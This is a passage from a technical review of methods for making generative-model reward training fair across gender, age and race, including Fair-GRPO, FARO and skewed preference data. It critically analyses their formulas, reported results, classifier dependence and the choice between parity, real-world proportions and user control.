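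Under the same rule, a fixed bonus cannot balance every prompt. A bonus of 2.2β that lowers the share of men from 97% to 78% on one prompt would lower it from 20% to 3% on another.

Cai and colleagues suggest mixing man-preferring and woman-preferring pairs until the output is balanced. If women win a share q of otherwise equal pairs, the logistic loss used for reward models is smallest at a score gap of ln[q/(1 − q)] in women's favor. Balancing a generator that produces nine men for every woman requires a gap of 0.22 when β = 0.1, so women would need to win 55% of the pairs. With β = 1, they would need to win 90%. The right mixture depends on both the generator and the tuning settings, so a dataset that balances one generator could skew another.

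### Rewarding a balanced set of images

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, avoid a fixed bonus by scoring each image against others made from the same prompt. Their method, Fair-GRPO, generates N = 20 images per prompt and uses classifiers to label each person's gender, age group and race. An image in category k receives

r(k) = log[(N − N_k) / N_k]

where N_k is the number of images in that category. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average over the categories, so that an even split gives a reward of zero. It then limits each reward to between −5 and 5 and adds up the three attributes.

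If 16 of the 20 images show men, each image of a man gets a reward of log(4/16) = −1.39 and each image of a woman gets 1.39. With ten of each, both rewards are zero and the correction stops. If women become the majority, the signs reverse. The correction therefore adapts to each prompt. A penalty keeps the tuned generator close to the original.

To measure balance, Chen and colleagues calculate the entropy of the labels for each attribute, scaled to run from 0 (one category only) to 1 (an even split), and take the geometric mean over the three attributes. They do this for neutral prompts and for prompts with nine descriptors, such as "aggressive" and "successful". For the descriptors, they report the 10th percentile, which reflects the least balanced ones:

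| Generator and method | Neutral prompts | Least balanced descriptors | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.671 | 0.640 | 0.208 | 5.79 |
| With EFA, an earlier method | 0.722 | 0.695 | 0.209 | 5.78 |
| With Fair-GRPO | 0.859 | 0.723 | 0.207 | 5.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.732 | 0.371 | 0.212 | 5.79 |
| With fine-tuning on labelled faces | 0.755 | 0.472 | 0.202 | 5.34 |
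| With Fair-GRPO | 0.822 | 0.558 | 0.212 | 5.76 |

For neutral prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender entropy rose from 0.81 to 0.95, equivalent to going from a 75–25 split to about 62–38. Race entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.90. PickScore and the aesthetic score hardly changed.

Another quality measure, FID, improved from 143 to 135 on the newer generator. FID compares generated images with a set of real photographs. Here, those photographs came largely from collections such as FairFace, which is balanced by race. A more varied set of generated faces could therefore improve FID without looking more realistic.

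The gains on Stable Diffusion 3.5 were uneven. The share of the more common gender, calculated from entropy, fell from 99.5% to 91% for "aggressive" and from 97.5% to 91% for "intelligent", but rose from 73% to 79% for "professional" and from 92% to 94.5% for "successful". Gender balance got worse for three of the nine descriptors, and age balance got worse for five. The researchers describe the training prompts as neutral, and balancing the people generated for neutral prompts may not undo the generator's associations with a particular word.

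The results also depend heavily on the classifiers, which supply both the reward and the measurements. On 518 generated images that people had labelled, they identified gender correctly 97.9% of the time, age 95.4% and race 92.3%. Systematic errors would shift the outcome. For example, if a classifier labelled a tenth of women as men and made no other mistakes, a generator measured as balanced would be drawing 56% women.

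Chen and colleagues found that the reward and the fairness score rose together during training. They took this as evidence that the generator was not exploiting the classifiers, but the same classifiers produce both numbers, so both would also rise if the generator were exploiting them. Human labels would be a better check.

### Fairness constraints during reward training

A reward model can also learn under a fairness constraint. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, developed such a method (FARO) for language models. Each pair of answers in the training data carries a group label S, such as a gender mentioned in the prompt or the gender of the user. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. The simplest constraint, demographic parity, requires the average of p to be similar for every two groups i and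 j:

|E[p | S = i] − E[p | S = j]| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. There are two alternatives. Equalised odds makes the comparison separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. Counterfactual fairness, as the paper defines it, makes it among people who share a trait that may legitimately matter, such as age. Training then solves

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0 of L(φ) + λ · C(φ)

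Here φ is the reward model's weights, L is the usual preference loss, and C measures how far the model violates the constraints. The penalties λ grow as long as the violations continue.

Choi and colleagues then present a proof that fairness passes from the reward to the tuned model. Suppose developers tune the same language model twice with the same β, once with an ordinary reward and once with a constrained one. If Δ is the largest difference between groups in the tuned model's behaviour, the theorem states

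Δ(constrained) ≤ Δ(ordinary) + ε

where ε is a small error from imperfect training. The argument relies on the exponential-weighting rule, under which raising an answer's reward makes that answer more likely. From this the researchers infer that a less biased reward cannot produce a more biased model.

That inference does not account for bias in the starting model. If a generator draws men 90% of the time, an ordinary reward that favours women by 2.2β would bring it to an even split, while the constrained reward, which is neutral, would leave it at 90%. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that the ordinary reward does not counteract the starting model's bias.

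The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records people's backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, bias on questions without enough information to answer fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with a demographic parity constraint, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. These changes are relative to the original language model, so isolating the constraint's effect would require a comparison with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints. The reward models also only chose between given answers, so this result does not test whether fairness persists after tuning.

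Applying the method to images would require several more things to be true:

- **The group labels describe the people in the pictures.** In the language version, a label belongs to the prompt or the user, so both answers in a pair share it.
- **The constraint applies to the scores of matched pictures.** Equal values of p mean only that the model predicts people's choices equally well for each group. If annotators favour attractive faces in every group, a model can satisfy the constraint by learning that preference.
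- **The constraint still holds for the images that the tuned generator produces.** In the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, score gaps between finished images were an imperfect guide to the effects of optimisation.
- **The tuning follows the exponential-weighting rule.** Optimising the starting noise with ReNO does not, because nothing pulls the image back towards the original.

### Labels, attributes and targets

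| Approach | Labels it needs | Attributes tested | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score correction | A predicted attractiveness rating for every image it scores | Attractiveness | Scores that do not depend on attractiveness |
| Skewed preference data | The gender of the person in each training picture | Gender | None built in, so the result depends on the generator and the tuning |
| Fair-GRPO | Predicted categories for every image during tuning | Gender, age and race | Equal shares, unless the developer enters others |
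| FARO | A group for each preference pair | Social groups in text tasks | Equal average preference probabilities, within a tolerance |

A generator corrected with skewed data or Fair-GRPO needs no more demographic labels after tuning, but the score correction needs a predicted label for every new image. Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore requires human reference captions instead of demographic labels.

Any of these methods would be difficult to extend to disability, religion or social class, because pictures often don't show them. Even for race, the target depends on the choice of categories. An even split across the five racial categories Chen and colleagues use makes 20% of people Indian, but with the seven groups of Cai and colleagues it would be 14%. Chen and colleagues also combine Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category, "Others", because annotators and classifiers had trouble telling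 them apart. Either group could therefore disappear from the output without affecting the fairness score.

Fair-GRPO also balances each attribute separately. A generator could draw equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of young, middle-aged and elderly people, while making nearly all the elderly people men. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose rewarding balance across combinations of attributes.

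### Parity, real-world proportions and user control

The case for parity is strongest when a prompt gives no reason to expect one group over another. "A person is baking cookies" does not imply a gender, so a large departure from an even split shows the generator's default. Parity also keeps small groups visible. But it can be plainly wrong for historical subjects, and Cai and colleagues use it only as a benchmark for detecting skew. They state that the appropriate proportions may vary with the activity, place and culture.

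Real-world proportions suit pictures meant to inform, such as illustrations for a report on a country's workforce. A generator that showed equal numbers of male and female mechanics would give readers a false impression of the trade. But someone must choose the country and the year, and the figures may reflect past discrimination. Rare groups would also seldom appear. If 5% of mechanics are women, a user who generates ten pictures of mechanics has a 60% chance of seeing no women. Fair-GRPO could target real-world proportions with a small change to its reward, but Chen and colleagues describe this option without testing it.

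User control means that the generator follows any attribute the prompt names, whatever its default. The optimised generators that produced an attractive face when prompted for "an unattractive face" did not give users this control. The score correction of Mannering and colleagues does not fix this, because it subtracts the same amount per unit of attractiveness whatever the prompt requests. Fair-GRPO could weaken user control if developers applied it to prompts such as "a male nurse", because it would reward pictures of women. Its published check on ordinary prompts covers five scenes and objects, including a café and a park, so it does not test this case.

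User control can be combined with either parity or real-world proportions, which would set the default for prompts that name no attribute. Cai and colleagues argue that developers should choose this default with the communities affected. They also warn that people could use the same technique to exclude others on purpose, since their own reward model that preferred men nearly removed women from the videos.

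Developers can avoid much of this dispute in the reward model by giving equal scores to pictures that fit the prompt equally well and differ only in the person's race or gender. Equal scores are appropriate whether the developer wants parity or real-world proportions. The developer can then set the default in the generator, where users can see it and override it.
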